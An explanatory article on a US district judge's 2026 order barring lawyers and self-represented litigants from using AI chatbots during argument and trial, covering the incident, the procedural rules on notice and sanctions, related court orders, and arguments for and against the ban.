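# The US federal court order barring AI chatbots during argument and trial

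## The hearing and the order

On 30 November 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a US district judge in the Southern District of Illinois, barred lawyers and people representing themselves from using artificial intelligence (AI) while arguing before her or during a trial in her courtroom. She issued the order in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, a workplace disability suit. At a hearing in that case earlier in the month, the worker's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, had consulted an AI system on his phone to answer nearly all her questions. Reuters reported the order the same day, and the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, covered it on 1 December in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026).

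American judges had already dealt with AI many times by then, mostly in written filings. According to Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, judges have scolded lawyers in hundreds of cases for briefs with fake citations generated by AI. Such fabrications are usually called hallucinations, a term for content that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or has no source. Rosenstengel instead criticized Applewhite for letting AI argue for him live, apparently without checking what it gave him. She did not accuse him of using fabricated material.

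A district judge presides over a federal trial court, where most federal cases begin. Much of a civil case there happens in writing. Each side files its arguments as briefs, and the judge can often decide from those alone. Oral argument is the part of a hearing in which lawyers present their case aloud and answer the judge's questions. Rosenstengel publishes instructions for the people who appear before her. In the version from two years earlier, *Case Management Procedures*, Rosenstengel (2024) told lawyers that she may hold a hearing on a dispositive motion (a request for a ruling that could end all or part of a case) but does not always do so. A party can ask for one. So when such a hearing takes place, someone has usually thought that the briefs left something to discuss.

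Much of that discussion concerns the record, which consists of the filings, testimony and exhibits on which the court must base its decision. A lawyer's argument helps guide the judge through the evidence but is not itself evidence. A judge who wants to know exactly where a witness said something will ask the lawyer, who may find it hard to answer on the spot if the case has years of paperwork behind it.

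### What happened in the courtroom

The hearing took place in East St. Louis in November. *美国一律师庭审几乎全靠AI，气坏法官* (伊文, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, dates it to early in the month. The public account comes mainly from Rosenstengel's own order, and *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes the order at some length.

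When Rosenstengel asked Applewhite a question, he requested a moment before answering. He explained that he was "just writing notes" into his "system", which "pulls up my record for me". Rosenstengel agreed, later writing that she did so because she appreciated "the importance of accuracy". She had no obvious reason to object at that point. He had described a quick way to find a document, and lawyers have long leafed through binders at the lectern. After a few seconds he resumed his argument, "largely reading directly from a device in front of him".

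Applewhite did the same with the questions that followed. He typed on his phone, waited, and read out what came back, hardly looking up from the screen. His replies sometimes took 20 to 30 seconds, Raw Story reported, so some later pauses were much longer than the first.

Rosenstengel eventually asked the lawyer whether he was using AI, and he readily said yes. According to *美国一律师打官司照着AI回答内容辩护，气得法官修改法庭准则* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, he told her that he had taken great care the night before to make sure the system drew accurately on his record, and that this was part of his preparation to address her that day. He also told her, according to Raw Story, that he would be very limited without the system.

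Rosenstengel told him "to argue the case himself rather than relying on arguments generated by AI". He carried on as before. She did not raise the matter again during the hearing, a choice she described as within her discretion, but she wrote that her concerns remained.

She may not have known for certain what Applewhite did in that last stretch, since a judge on the bench can watch a lawyer type and read but normally cannot see his screen. In one passage, which IT之家 gives in Chinese, she wrote that he *seemed* to go on using AI for the whole hearing. In another, which Wilkins quotes in English, she wrote without qualification that "he continued to use it". The difference probably matters little, since Applewhite defended his conduct to Reuters on the day of the order, saying, as Davis relays, that he had used AI responsibly during the hearing.

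The judge and the lawyer seem to agree on the outline of events but disagree about how to describe them. Applewhite spoke of a system that retrieved information from his own case files. Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite was doing more than speeding up a search and that "he was almost entirely dependent on it to address the court".

The judge criticised how the lawyer worked, writing that she saw "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the output was accurate or whether the particular arguments served his client. Reuters noted, in a report summarised by Raw Story, that she did not write that any of his answers were wrong. The published accounts of the order do not mention her saying they were right, either. Her criticism would apply even if every answer were correct, so the episode is poor evidence of whether the AI system is good or bad.

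### The lawsuit

The client was Darren Huffman, who had worked for U.S. Steel. EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026) reports that he accused the company of failing to accommodate his disability and of retaliating against him. American employers generally have to provide reasonable accommodations, which are changes to the job or workplace that let a disabled person do the work. Retaliation means punishing an employee for asserting a legal right.

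Accounts of the retaliation claim differ slightly. Raw Story ties it to Huffman's disability, while EconoTimes and IT之家 tie it to his having gone to court. The second version is more specific, and if it is right, Huffman had taken legal action against the company before the alleged retaliation.

Raw Story reports that Rosenstengel dismissed Huffman's suit and that U.S. Steel, which denied wrongdoing, welcomed the ruling. She may have granted summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial when the evidence, even read in the losing side's favour, could not support a verdict for that side. The evidence for this is weak. *Judge blasts lawyer for using AI to guide responses during hearing* (Bilyk, 2026), a Legal Newsline report, lists summary judgment among its topics. Summary judgment would fit what happened at the hearing, because argument on such a motion is largely about what the record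 contains, and a lawyer who cannot find his way around the record can argue little.

Rosenstengel said that the grounds for her ruling had nothing to do with the AI issue. This fits the way courts are supposed to decide cases. The evidence was in the record and the briefs had set out the law before Applewhite argued, and his reading from a phone changed neither. Her statement is also compatible with her worry that he had not considered whether the arguments served Huffman, because a lawyer can put a client at risk even in a case the client would have lost anyway. Still, the statement is her own account of her reasoning, and a reader might doubt it given how strongly she felt about the way he had argued.

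This outcome is easily confused with another ruling from the same court. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge, Mark Beatty, let a dyslexic worker at an Illinois plant take most of his disability claims against U.S. Steel to trial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *U.S. Steel Worker Advances Most Dyslexia Bias Claims* (2026). Only the accommodation claims failed, because the worker's own evidence was that he could do the job without any accommodation. That worker was almost certainly not Huffman. The judge, the court and the split result all match Beatty (2026), in *James Norris v. U.S. Steel Corp*, which is a different employee's suit with its own case number. (Magistrate judges handle matters that district judges refer to them, and can run a whole civil case if both sides agree.) Rosenstengel also told lawyers in 2024 that she handles nearly all the motions in her cases herself, which makes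 it less likely that Beatty was ruling on Huffman's claims. The partial win in March therefore doesn't show how strong Huffman's claims were, and Rosenstengel's ruling against Huffman did not undo it.

### No sanction, but a new rule

A sanction is a penalty for misconduct in a case, such as a fine or removal from the case. Rosenstengel did not sanction Applewhite, whom she called capable, and EconoTimes reports that she does not intend to. This was fairly lenient, since he had continued after she told him to stop. She instead changed her practice guidelines, the rules a judge publishes for people who appear before that judge. The change probably matters more to the next lawyer than to Applewhite, because anyone who now does what he did will be breaking a written rule rather than ignoring a spoken warning.

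The 2024 version of those guidelines runs to 20 pages and mostly covers routine matters. Rosenstengel wanted proposed orders in 12-point Book Antiqua and exhibits marked with numbers and no letters. Trials normally stopped for lunch around noon. She was relaxed about courtroom demeanour. Lawyers could sit or stand wherever they liked while speaking, as long as everyone could hear them, and they did not need permission to approach a witness.

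The new sentence has a different tone. It provides that "under no circumstances" may a lawyer or self-represented litigant "use AI when presenting an argument before the Court or during ...". *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that the update would "reflect what [the court] previously thought went without saying".

The rule is broader than the incident behind it. Applewhite read answers aloud, but the rule says "use", which on an ordinary reading includes a silent search. It makes no exception for a closed system, an AI system that draws on a fixed set of the user's own documents and not the internet, although Applewhite said he had that kind. The rule also lists "during trial" separately from presenting an argument. Taken literally, this covers a lawyer who uses AI to look up an exhibit while a witness is testifying, even if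 the lawyer is not addressing the judge. It is unclear whether Rosenstengel would enforce the rule that far.

The order bars live AI use, meaning consulting an AI system during a hearing or trial. The sentence does not mention the work lawyers do before they come to court, and 伊文 stresses that the order is not a general ban on lawyers using AI. Drafting a brief with an AI system reportedly remains allowed, and presumably so does using one to rehearse for oral argument. According to EconoTimes, Rosenstengel accepted that AI can assist a lawyer but not replace the lawyer's own judgment. She also added a footnote for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The law professor Eugene Volokh reproduced the footnote in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026).

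The ban applies to people who appear before Rosenstengel, not to everyone in the Illinois courts or the federal courts, but some headlines make it sound broader. The ABA Journal's page title doesn't say whose courtroom the ban covers, although Davis does in the first sentence. A reader who saw only the EconoTimes headline, which refers to an "Illinois judge", might think the ban was a rule of the Illinois courts.

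Even her colleagues in the Southern District of Illinois can have different requirements. In her 2024 procedures, Rosenstengel warned lawyers that other judges did not use her form for the final pretrial order, which the parties prepare shortly before trial. A lawyer may have to put an AI system away for a morning hearing before her, but could use it that afternoon before another judge who doesn't object. The Illinois state courts are a separate system. The state's Supreme Court does not require lawyers to disclose that they have used AI, but expects them to review and verify AI-generated material before they submit it, according to EconoTimes. Rosenstengel's authority over her own courtroom is also limited. She wrote in 2024 that where her preferences conflict with the Federal Rules of Civil or Criminal Procedure, the national rules for cases in federal trial courts, the Federal Rules govern.

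## A judge's power to restrict AI in court

The Federal Rules override Rosenstengel's preferences where they conflict, but also give her the authority to set them. Under *Rule 83* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge "may regulate practice in any manner consistent with federal law", the national rules and the local rules that the district's judges adopt together. This broad authority lets each judge decide matters the national rules don't cover, such as where lawyers stand, how they number their exhibits and whether they can use AI at oral argument.

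Lawyers usually call a judge's rule a standing order when it applies to all of her cases or to a class of them. J. Campbell Barker (2024), a federal trial judge in Texas, traced the authority for such orders partly to a statute that lets a single judge exercise a district court's power over a case. Rosenstengel's rule therefore needed no vote of her colleagues and applies only to her own cases.

### Notice before punishment

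Under the second sentence of Rule 83(b), a judge may not impose a "sanction or other disadvantage" on someone for breaking a requirement that appears only in her own rules unless that person had "actual notice" of it in that particular case. A lawyer may appear before dozens of judges with different preferences, and the sentence protects someone who has honestly missed one.

The timing of the judge's warning matters a lot for Applewhite. Rosenstengel's published 2024 procedures had no AI rule, and she seems not to have added one before the hearing, since she described the new sentence on AI as something she had thought went without saying. So he probably had no notice of any ban while he answered the early questions, and the judge had even agreed to his first pause.

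The judge then told him to argue the case himself. Hearing this directly from her was about as clear as notice could be, so Rule 83(b) would have given him little protection from then on. He could still have disputed what the instruction meant, since it concerned arguments and he described his system as a way to retrieve information. The new rule leaves less room for that reply.

Rule 83(b) requires notice only of requirements that appear nowhere in federal law, the federal rules or the local rules, and people need notice of Rosenstengel's ban because part of it is new. Lawyers already had to understand what they were telling a judge, but no national rule barred them from looking at an AI system while they spoke. Someone might object that Applewhite needed no notice because, if the ban really went without saying, perhaps existing law already contained it. Some judges do see AI orders this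 way. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, distinguishes orders about a court's "idiosyncrasies" from "terse reminders" of duties that everyone already has, and treats AI as a subject for a reminder. That makes sense for an order about checking documents before filing them, but less sense for a ban on using AI while speaking in court.

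Posting the new guidelines on the court's website may not be enough. The committee that drafts the rules explained in a note to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure what would count. A judge can give the litigants a copy of her practices, or attach instructions to the notice that sets a conference or trial. She can also enter an order in the case that adopts her standing order and tells people how to get it. None of this is difficult for Rosenstengel, who already sends the parties an electronic notice when she sets a hearing. The step matters most for self-represented litigants, who are less likely to go looking for a judge's guidelines. (The federal rules for criminal cases contain a nearly identical notice requirement, so the same applies to her criminal trials.)

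The notice requirement restricts penalties, but a judge can still tell a lawyer to put his phone away, because the instruction itself gives notice. A person who has never heard of the ban can probably expect a warning first and a penalty only if they continue.

Neither Davis's report nor the passages of the order that Wilkins quotes give a reason for Rosenstengel's decision not to sanction Applewhite, so we can't conclude that she based it on Rule 83(b). The rule's notice requirement would also be an incomplete explanation, because lack of notice covers only what he did before the warning.

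### Why Rule 11 is a poor fit

When a brief cites a case that an AI system made up, judges usually turn to Rule 11 of the same Federal Rules. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, many use it to remind lawyers and self-represented litigants that the legal contentions in a "pleading, motion, or other paper" must be "warranted by existing law". Under the rule, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry first, and a nonexistent case is good evidence that they didn't. Bankruptcy courts have a matching rule. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, records one court's warning that lawyers who blindly rely on AI and cite fake cases are violating that rule "and will be sanctioned".

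Applewhite answered orally rather than in a court paper. The drafting committee wrote in its 1993 note to Rule 11 that the rule does not cover matters first raised in an oral presentation, because lawyers speaking in court may say things they would not have said with more time for study.

Rule 11 covers some speech in court, because a person can "present" a paper by later advocating what it says. Suppose a brief says a manager refused to move an injured worker to a lighter job, and the lawyer then learns that the manager agreed to the move. If the lawyer still argues at the hearing that the manager refused, Rule 11 applies. But if the lawyer first makes that claim at the hearing, because an AI system has just put it on the lawyer's screen, Rule 11 does not apply, even though the judge hears the same false statement.

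The rule's procedure also requires a document. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the request on the offending side and give it 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A lawyer cannot withdraw a spoken statement after the hearing has ended. A judge who acts on her own does not have to wait, but she still needs a paper to object to.

The committee was lenient about speech because it had in mind lawyers who blurt something out. That reason doesn't fit Applewhite well, since he was reading prepared text, even if it was prepared only seconds earlier. One could argue that a machine's paragraph read aloud word for word is more like a brief than an off-the-cuff remark, and that might be a good reason to amend the rule someday. But Rule 11 currently depends on whether someone gave the court a paper, and Applewhite kept his text on his phone.

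### What a judge can still punish

Courts also have inherent power, the authority they hold as courts to keep order and protect their proceedings. It applies even when no one has filed a paper. Christopher Boyko, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio, cited both inherent power and Rule 11 when he banned AI from the preparation of filings. A judge who bans live AI use has to rely much more on inherent power, along with her power to regulate practice under Rule 83(b).

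Inherent power is wide, but judges are supposed to use it sparingly. A judge ordinarily has to find bad faith before using it to make a lawyer pay the other side's fees. Applewhite admitted his AI use when she asked, which does not look much like bad faith, at least before the warning. Any award would also be small, because the Supreme Court held in 2017 that such awards can cover only fees the innocent side incurred solely because of the misconduct. Even forty pauses of half a minute each would take up 20 minutes of the opposing lawyers' time.

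A federal statute, section 1927 of Title 28, lets a court make a lawyer pay the extra costs of dragging out a case unreasonably and vexatiously. It covers conduct as well as written filings, but slow answers at one hearing would seldom qualify.

Contempt is a closer fit, because a federal court can punish people who disobey its lawful orders, including spoken ones, and Applewhite carried on after such an order. He could have replied, fairly persuasively, that he understood the instruction to allow searches of the record and that Rosenstengel watched him continue without raising the matter again. Contempt generally requires a clear command and a deliberate refusal, and her silence makes the refusal harder to prove. A written rule would make the next case simpler.

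A lawyer's ethical duties apply to spoken argument as well as written work, and a judge who thinks a lawyer has broken them can refer the matter for discipline to the state body that licenses lawyers. A federal court can also suspend a lawyer from practising before it. Self-represented litigants have no licence to lose, so with them a judge has to rely on her own orders and the penalties for disobeying them.

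On most civil motions, a judge who thinks she is hearing an AI-generated argument can end oral argument and rule on what both sides have filed. This is her simplest option, and it involves no penalty. It would not work at a trial, where evidence is presented live and someone has to question the witnesses.

### The challenge in *Hessert*

A lawyer who wanted to attack the ban itself would probably argue that it was unconstitutional. In April 2026 a plaintiff tried this against a milder rule in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, in the federal court in Colorado. He asked Judge Nina Wang to set aside a reference to her standing order on AI, and she refused.

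The order he challenged appears to be the one that took effect in December 2025. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing to include a signed statement about whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. If someone did, each person who helped draft the filing must certify that a human checked the AI's language for accuracy and that the cited authorities exist. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the statement, but the party can correct and refile it.

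Hessert argued that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling him to speak, and that it denied him due process and equal protection. He also argued that it intruded on work product, the material that lawyers and litigants prepare for a case and can usually keep from the other side, and he accused the judge of legislating from the bench. Wang rejected all five objections in one sentence: "These arguments are without merit." *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the passage and supplies some of the reasoning she left out.

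The post focuses on free speech. Courts routinely require briefs to include items such as word counts, tables of contents and certificates that the other side has been sent a copy. They also restrict what people may say, for instance by excluding inadmissible evidence and personal insults. The First Amendment generally allows such rules. The post accepts that a judge might go too far by compelling a viewpoint, for example by requiring every brief to include the Pledge of Allegiance, but a statement about whether someone used ChatGPT expresses no viewpoint.

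The other four objections are not much stronger. Due process mainly requires fair notice and a chance to respond, and a published order that lets people refile a defective document provides a good deal of both. The certificate rule treats people alike, since even those who did not use AI must sign one. Courts also normally accept a distinction of this sort if there is a sensible reason for it.

The work product objection is slightly stronger. One of Wang's sample certificates names the AI system and states that the client was told about its use and agreed. That comes close to revealing private dealings between lawyer and client, although Wang offered the samples only as illustrations. The order does not require anyone to reveal their prompts or the system's responses. Nor is a judge legislating from the bench by regulating practice, because Rule 83(b) expressly allows it.

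Wang was very probably right, but her ruling carries little weight as a precedent. She was judging her own order, and she did so in a single sentence. In the same decision, she warned the plaintiff that she might restrict his filings if he submitted more duplicative or frivolous motions. Her decision does not bind a judge in Illinois, or even another judge in Colorado. A challenge from a large law firm with a sympathetic client would produce a fuller ruling.

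### From disclosure to prohibition

Some of the reasoning that defends Wang's order applies even more easily to Rosenstengel's. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the principle that in the courtroom itself, "whatever right to 'free speech' an attorney has is extremely circumscribed". The post has to extend that principle to written filings, but Rosenstengel's ban already concerns speech in a courtroom. Lawyers also remain free to make any argument they like without the AI system. The ban requires no certification, so it raises less of a work product problem, except perhaps when a judge asks a lawyer what is on his screen.

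Due process and equal protection raise harder questions. A certificate requires only a sentence or two from its author, while a ban takes away a tool that the person may depend on. Applewhite, a trained lawyer, said that he would be very limited without his AI tool. A self-represented litigant who cannot keep track of a long record might say the same with more justification, and could argue that the ban denies them a real chance to be heard. That question did not arise in *Hessert*, because the plaintiff could use as much AI as he liked if he disclosed it.

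Rosenstengel could reasonably answer that the ban leaves people free to prepare with AI, and that nobody has a general right to oral argument on a civil motion, so a person who argues badly without a chatbot still has a brief for her to read. This answer is weaker at trial, and weakest for criminal defendants who represent themselves, because they cannot rely on a brief and have much more to lose. If a court ever finds the rule unconstitutional as applied to someone, that person will probably be a self-represented criminal defendant. A constitutional challenge by a paid lawyer at a motion hearing seems to have almost no chance of success.

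Some judges had banned AI outright before 2026, but those bans covered filings. Boyko threatened violators with sanctions ranging from striking the document to contempt and dismissal of the lawsuit. He exempted legal search engines such as Westlaw and general ones such as Google. Rosenstengel's ban has no such exemption, and Boyko's would be hard to apply today because many search engines now show AI answers above their results. In Chicago, Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman also prohibited AI in filings. That such orders have survived suggests that lawyers accept them or find it easier to comply than to fight, but it doesn't establish that an appeals court would uphold them.

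### From filings to the lectern

Judges began writing AI rules for filings because that was where they first encountered problems with AI. In May 2023 it emerged that a New York lawyer named Schwartz had filed a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT. Within weeks, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked its work against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Fortune's *Prone to hallucinations and bias* (2023) quotes the order, in which Starr objected that AI systems hallucinate and could be biased, since their programmers, unlike lawyers, swear no oath to set aside their prejudices.

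Starr listed some good uses for AI, including "anticipated questions at oral argument". He evidently meant preparation, which Rosenstengel's rule doesn't restrict. Still, the two judges restricted AI at nearly opposite points, since Starr distrusted it in briefs and Rosenstengel distrusts it at the hearing itself.

Illinois judges had issued several AI orders before hers. In April 2025 the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court, a state court north of Chicago, issued its *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation*. The order governs lawyers and self-represented litigants who appear before the court, and it defines AI broadly enough to include any machine-based system that generates text or recommendations. In September 2025 Judge Sarah Smith issued a standing order on AI in Madison County, just north of East St. Louis, so lawyers in the area could already expect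 AI rules in state court. The concern in Illinois was still mostly about documents. The law firm HeplerBroom's article *An Illinois Court Responds to Hallucinated Cases* describes a lawyer who admitted that ChatGPT had generated at least parts of his argument and that he had not verified the citations before filing.

Most of the trouble with AI in the courts still comes from filings. Wilkins notes that in September 2026 three judges in Florida warned that a "flood of filings" made with generative AI threatened the courts' ability to function. A typical judge probably sees many AI-assisted briefs for every person who reads from a chatbot at the lectern.

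The idea of using AI live in court predates Starr's order. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to use its AI system to feed answers through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials threatened legal action. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself before a New York appeals court, played a video in which an AI-generated man began to present his argument. He had permission to play a video but had not told the judges that the speaker would be AI-generated. They stopped it within seconds, and he argued the rest himself.

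A case described at ABA Techshow, the American Bar Association's legal technology conference, is closer to what Applewhite did. A person read AI-generated arguments aloud until they were told to stop. Futurism, the site that published Wilkins's article, has also covered a similar case, in which a male witness was caught using smart glasses to get advice during cross-examination.

In *Shanmugavelandy v. AbbVie*, a June 2025 Illinois case that Ropes & Gray include in their tracker, a self-represented plaintiff admitted at oral argument that he had used AI to draft his pleadings, contrary to Coleman's ban. The case is not another example of AI use during argument, because his admission concerned only the drafting.

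In New York, as in Rosenstengel's courtroom, the judges first dealt with the problem by telling one person to stop. Rosenstengel's new rule may be the first written ban in an American court aimed specifically at live AI use, though neither Davis nor Wilkins calls it that. It is safer to call it among the first, because several hundred federal trial judges, as well as state judges, can each publish their own rules, and a broadly worded order about AI in "proceedings" might already cover a hearing. Some courts also restrict phones and laptops in the courtroom, which can keep a chatbot out without mentioning AI.

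## The case for the ban

Rule 83 does not require a judge to explain her practice rules, but Rosenstengel gave several reasons for hers. According to Raw Story, she wrote that relying on AI undermines the live exchange central to oral argument, that a sophisticated tool cannot replace human judgment, and that no chatbot is licensed to practise law. She also objected that Applewhite did not appear to check the output or ask whether an argument helped his client. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and few support a ban as broad as hers.

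Most of them rest on duties that lawyers already had. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. Illinois has adopted a version close to the original. In July 2024, the ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 512 explained how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is only advisory, but state bars have built on it. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, which cites it, holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts old ones in a new setting. That guidance also covers AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI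 Rules Framework*.

### What oral argument is for

A lawyer can choose which questions to answer in a brief, but at oral argument the judge chooses the questions and will often ask about whatever the lawyer left out.

In an invented case, a warehouse worker hurts his back and asks his employer for a powered hoist. The employer refuses, and he sues for failure to accommodate his disability. The judge may test how far his position goes by asking whether an employer would also have to buy a hoist for someone who needed it one day a month. No document in the case contains the answer, so the worker's lawyer has to pick a limit that the judge can accept and that still covers his client. The judge may then press on a weak point, such as why the worker waited seven months before asking for the hoist. Or she may ask the lawyer to concede something so that she can concentrate on what the two sides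 dispute.

Written briefs can do some of this, but slowly. If an answer in a brief raises a new doubt, the judge has to order another round of briefs, while in court she can just ask.

### A true answer that hurts the client

Concessions are probably the riskiest part. Suppose the judge asks the worker's lawyer to concede that his client could not lift fifty pounds last June. The lawyer types the question into an AI system that holds the whole record. It returns a fluent paragraph that answers yes, stating that the worker's doctor limited him to twenty pounds on 3 June and that the worker testified he could not lift more. Both statements are true, and the page references are right. The lawyer reads the paragraph aloud and so makes the concession.

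The lifting limit helps the worker with one part of his claim and hurts him with another. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, he has to show that he has a disability, and a severe lifting limit is good evidence of that. He also has to show that he is "qualified", meaning that he can perform the essential functions of the job with or without a reasonable accommodation. If lifting fifty pounds is an essential function, the company's lawyer can now argue that the worker has admitted he could not do the job.

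A better answer would be that the worker could not lift fifty pounds by hand but could have moved the same load with the hoist he asked for, and that his side disputes whether the job requires lifting by hand at all. This answer is just as true, draws on the same record, and gives the judge the concession she wanted without giving up the worker's claim.

A lawyer can also hurt his client's case by making him sound too able rather than too limited, which is how the worker in *Norris* lost his accommodation claims. The lawyer has only a few seconds to see both risks.

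A bad answer can be hard to take back. Courts may treat a lawyer's clear and deliberate statement of fact as a judicial admission, which binds the client and removes the point from dispute. In the nineteenth-century case *Oscanyan v. Arms Co.*, an Ottoman consul sued a gun maker for commissions on sales to his own government. His lawyer described the arrangement so frankly in the opening statement that the trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Judges don't hold lawyers to every slip, and a prompt correction will often work, but the lawyer has to notice the concession first.

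Clients pay lawyers in large part to choose between truthful answers. A lawyer who reads straight from the screen may not know which answer he is giving until the judge has heard it. An AI system might well have produced the better answer, especially if it had the briefs as well as the evidence, but the lawyer may know things that his files don't contain, for example that the client would give up money to get his job back, or that the judge seemed relieved when he mentioned the hoist. Sometimes a plain yes is the right answer, because the judge is tired of evasion and the lawyer needs his credibility for better points.

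Rosenstengel's complaint that Applewhite showed no sign of weighing his client's interests is probably her best argument. Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise "independent professional judgment" when representing a client. The rule mostly concerns the private advice lawyers give, but its wording is broad enough to cover what they say for the client in court.

But her evidence was limited to what she could see from the bench. A lawyer who has worked on a case for years might recognise a dangerous sentence while reading and leave it out without anyone noticing. This objection makes it less certain that Applewhite failed his client, but it does little to defend a lawyer who reads out whatever the chatbot writes.

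### Whether a relayed answer spoils the exchange

The argument about the live exchange assumes that a judge needs to question someone who can commit to a position and explain it. If the lawyer only passes along text from an AI system, the judge's follow-up question goes to that system, and she waits while he types it in. She gets something like an extra brief, written in instalments. The closest professional duty is competence. Model Rule 1.1 requires the "thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation", and a lawyer who can't discuss his case without a phone has arguably not prepared enough.

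Adam Unikowsky, a Supreme Court advocate who thinks AI could present oral arguments, finds this sentimental. Law360 quotes him as objecting that precedent should not depend on a lawyer and judge "having a special moment of luminous kinship". He is right that the merit of a legal argument doesn't depend on who thought of it, so if an AI system has read the statute correctly, the judge should adopt that reading. But the judge in the warehouse case wanted to find out what the worker's side would give up, and that depends on a decision by someone with authority to make it.

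Unikowsky also claims, without giving a count, that stressed and badly prepared lawyers already read out AI answers in remote hearings, where a judge can't see what else is on their screens. If he is right and judges mostly haven't noticed, a relayed answer doesn't always feel different to the person asking. A supporter of the ban could reply that the judge wouldn't notice a careless concession either, because she would take it for an ordinary one.

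A post on the legal news site Above the Law answers him on behalf of people without lawyers. It argues that a conscientious judge will help a nervous, confused litigant by asking questions that bring out facts the litigant didn't know were useful. An AI system that has misunderstood the case will sound confident, so the judge has less reason to step in. This seems plausible, but it is one commentator's impression, and it applies only when the AI is wrong.

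The 2025 hearing in New York, where Jerome Dewald played a video of an AI-generated speaker, supports the ban less than it first appears to. One judge told him "you may stand up and give it to me", according to Above the Law's *Appellant Sends AI Avatar To Oral Argument Judges Are Not Pleased* (2025). He then seemed to read out the avatar's script, so the court wanted a person to speak but apparently tolerated the prepared words. The judge was also annoyed because she thought he had misled the court about why he needed the video, and she suspected him of promoting his business.

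Lawyers have long read aloud in court. They bring notes to the lectern, and when a question stumps them, a colleague may pass them a written note. Hardly anyone thinks this defeats the purpose of a hearing. A supporter of the ban can argue that these aids differ from a chatbot. The lawyer has normally thought about his own notes beforehand. The colleague knows the client and, if she is a lawyer, owes the client the same duties. Her note is usually a few words long, so the lawyer still has to turn it into an answer.

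But these differences need not hold. A lawyer could read a colleague's paragraph word for word, or glance at three words from an AI system and then answer for himself. The live-exchange argument is a much better reason to object to reading the paragraph than to glancing at the three words, but Rosenstengel's ban forbids the glance and does not mention colleagues.

### Handing over core tasks

Davis reports that Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI", presumably meaning deciding what to argue and how to answer. The ABA committee similarly wrote in Opinion 512 that lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims, or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgment.

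State bars have since applied this idea to AI agents. California's bar updated its guidance in May 2026 to stress that lawyers cannot delegate legal judgment even to autonomous systems, according to Internet for Lawyers, a site that tracks such guidance. On 3 December, three days after Rosenstengel's order, Robert (2026) reported in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* on a proposed opinion that AI agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial, and each question depends on the last answer. This is quite similar to oral argument, except that the lawyer asks the questions. The Florida opinion is still a proposal, however, and a lawyer reading from his phone is at least in the room, while an agent's user might not be.

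Lawyers often delegate important work. Junior lawyers draft the briefs that senior lawyers sign, and the person who argues a motion may not have written it. The Model Rules permit this if someone supervises the work. Arguably, lawyers should also be allowed to use AI output as long as they review it before the court hears it. The objection to delegation would then mostly concern whether the lawyer has checked the output.

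### Checking before speaking

The main duty here is candour. Model Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and requires him to correct a material one he has already made. A lawyer who unwittingly reads out an AI error has not lied, but the ABA's official comment on the rule sets a higher standard for statements made in open court as if from his own knowledge. He must know that the statement is true, or believe it after a "reasonably diligent inquiry". When a lawyer tells a judge that a doctor's note is dated 3 June, the judge will assume that somebody checked the note. This duty also fills part of the gap that Rule 11 leaves for spoken answers.

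Applewhite's best reply, reported by IT之家, is that he had checked his system the night before. Opinion 512 gives him some support, because it says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many contracts need not read every one if she has tested the tool by hand on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

Testing of this kind can show that a system finds the right documents, but it is much less informative about an argument the system writes later in reply to a new question. The contract lawyer also has time to go back if a summary looks odd. How much a lawyer can check in 20 or 30 seconds is partly a factual question, and depends on how often such systems make mistakes. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved a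 month before the order, treat verification as part of diligence. That fits well with Rosenstengel's complaint, which was about a lack of care.

### The missing licence

Chatbots don't hold law licences, and neither do legal databases, paralegals or students who write research memos. The licence belongs to the person who speaks, and Applewhite had one. The Alabama State Bar, following the ABA, holds lawyers fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI to create it. If a judge can discipline Applewhite for every word he says, requiring the chatbot to have a licence too would seem to add little.

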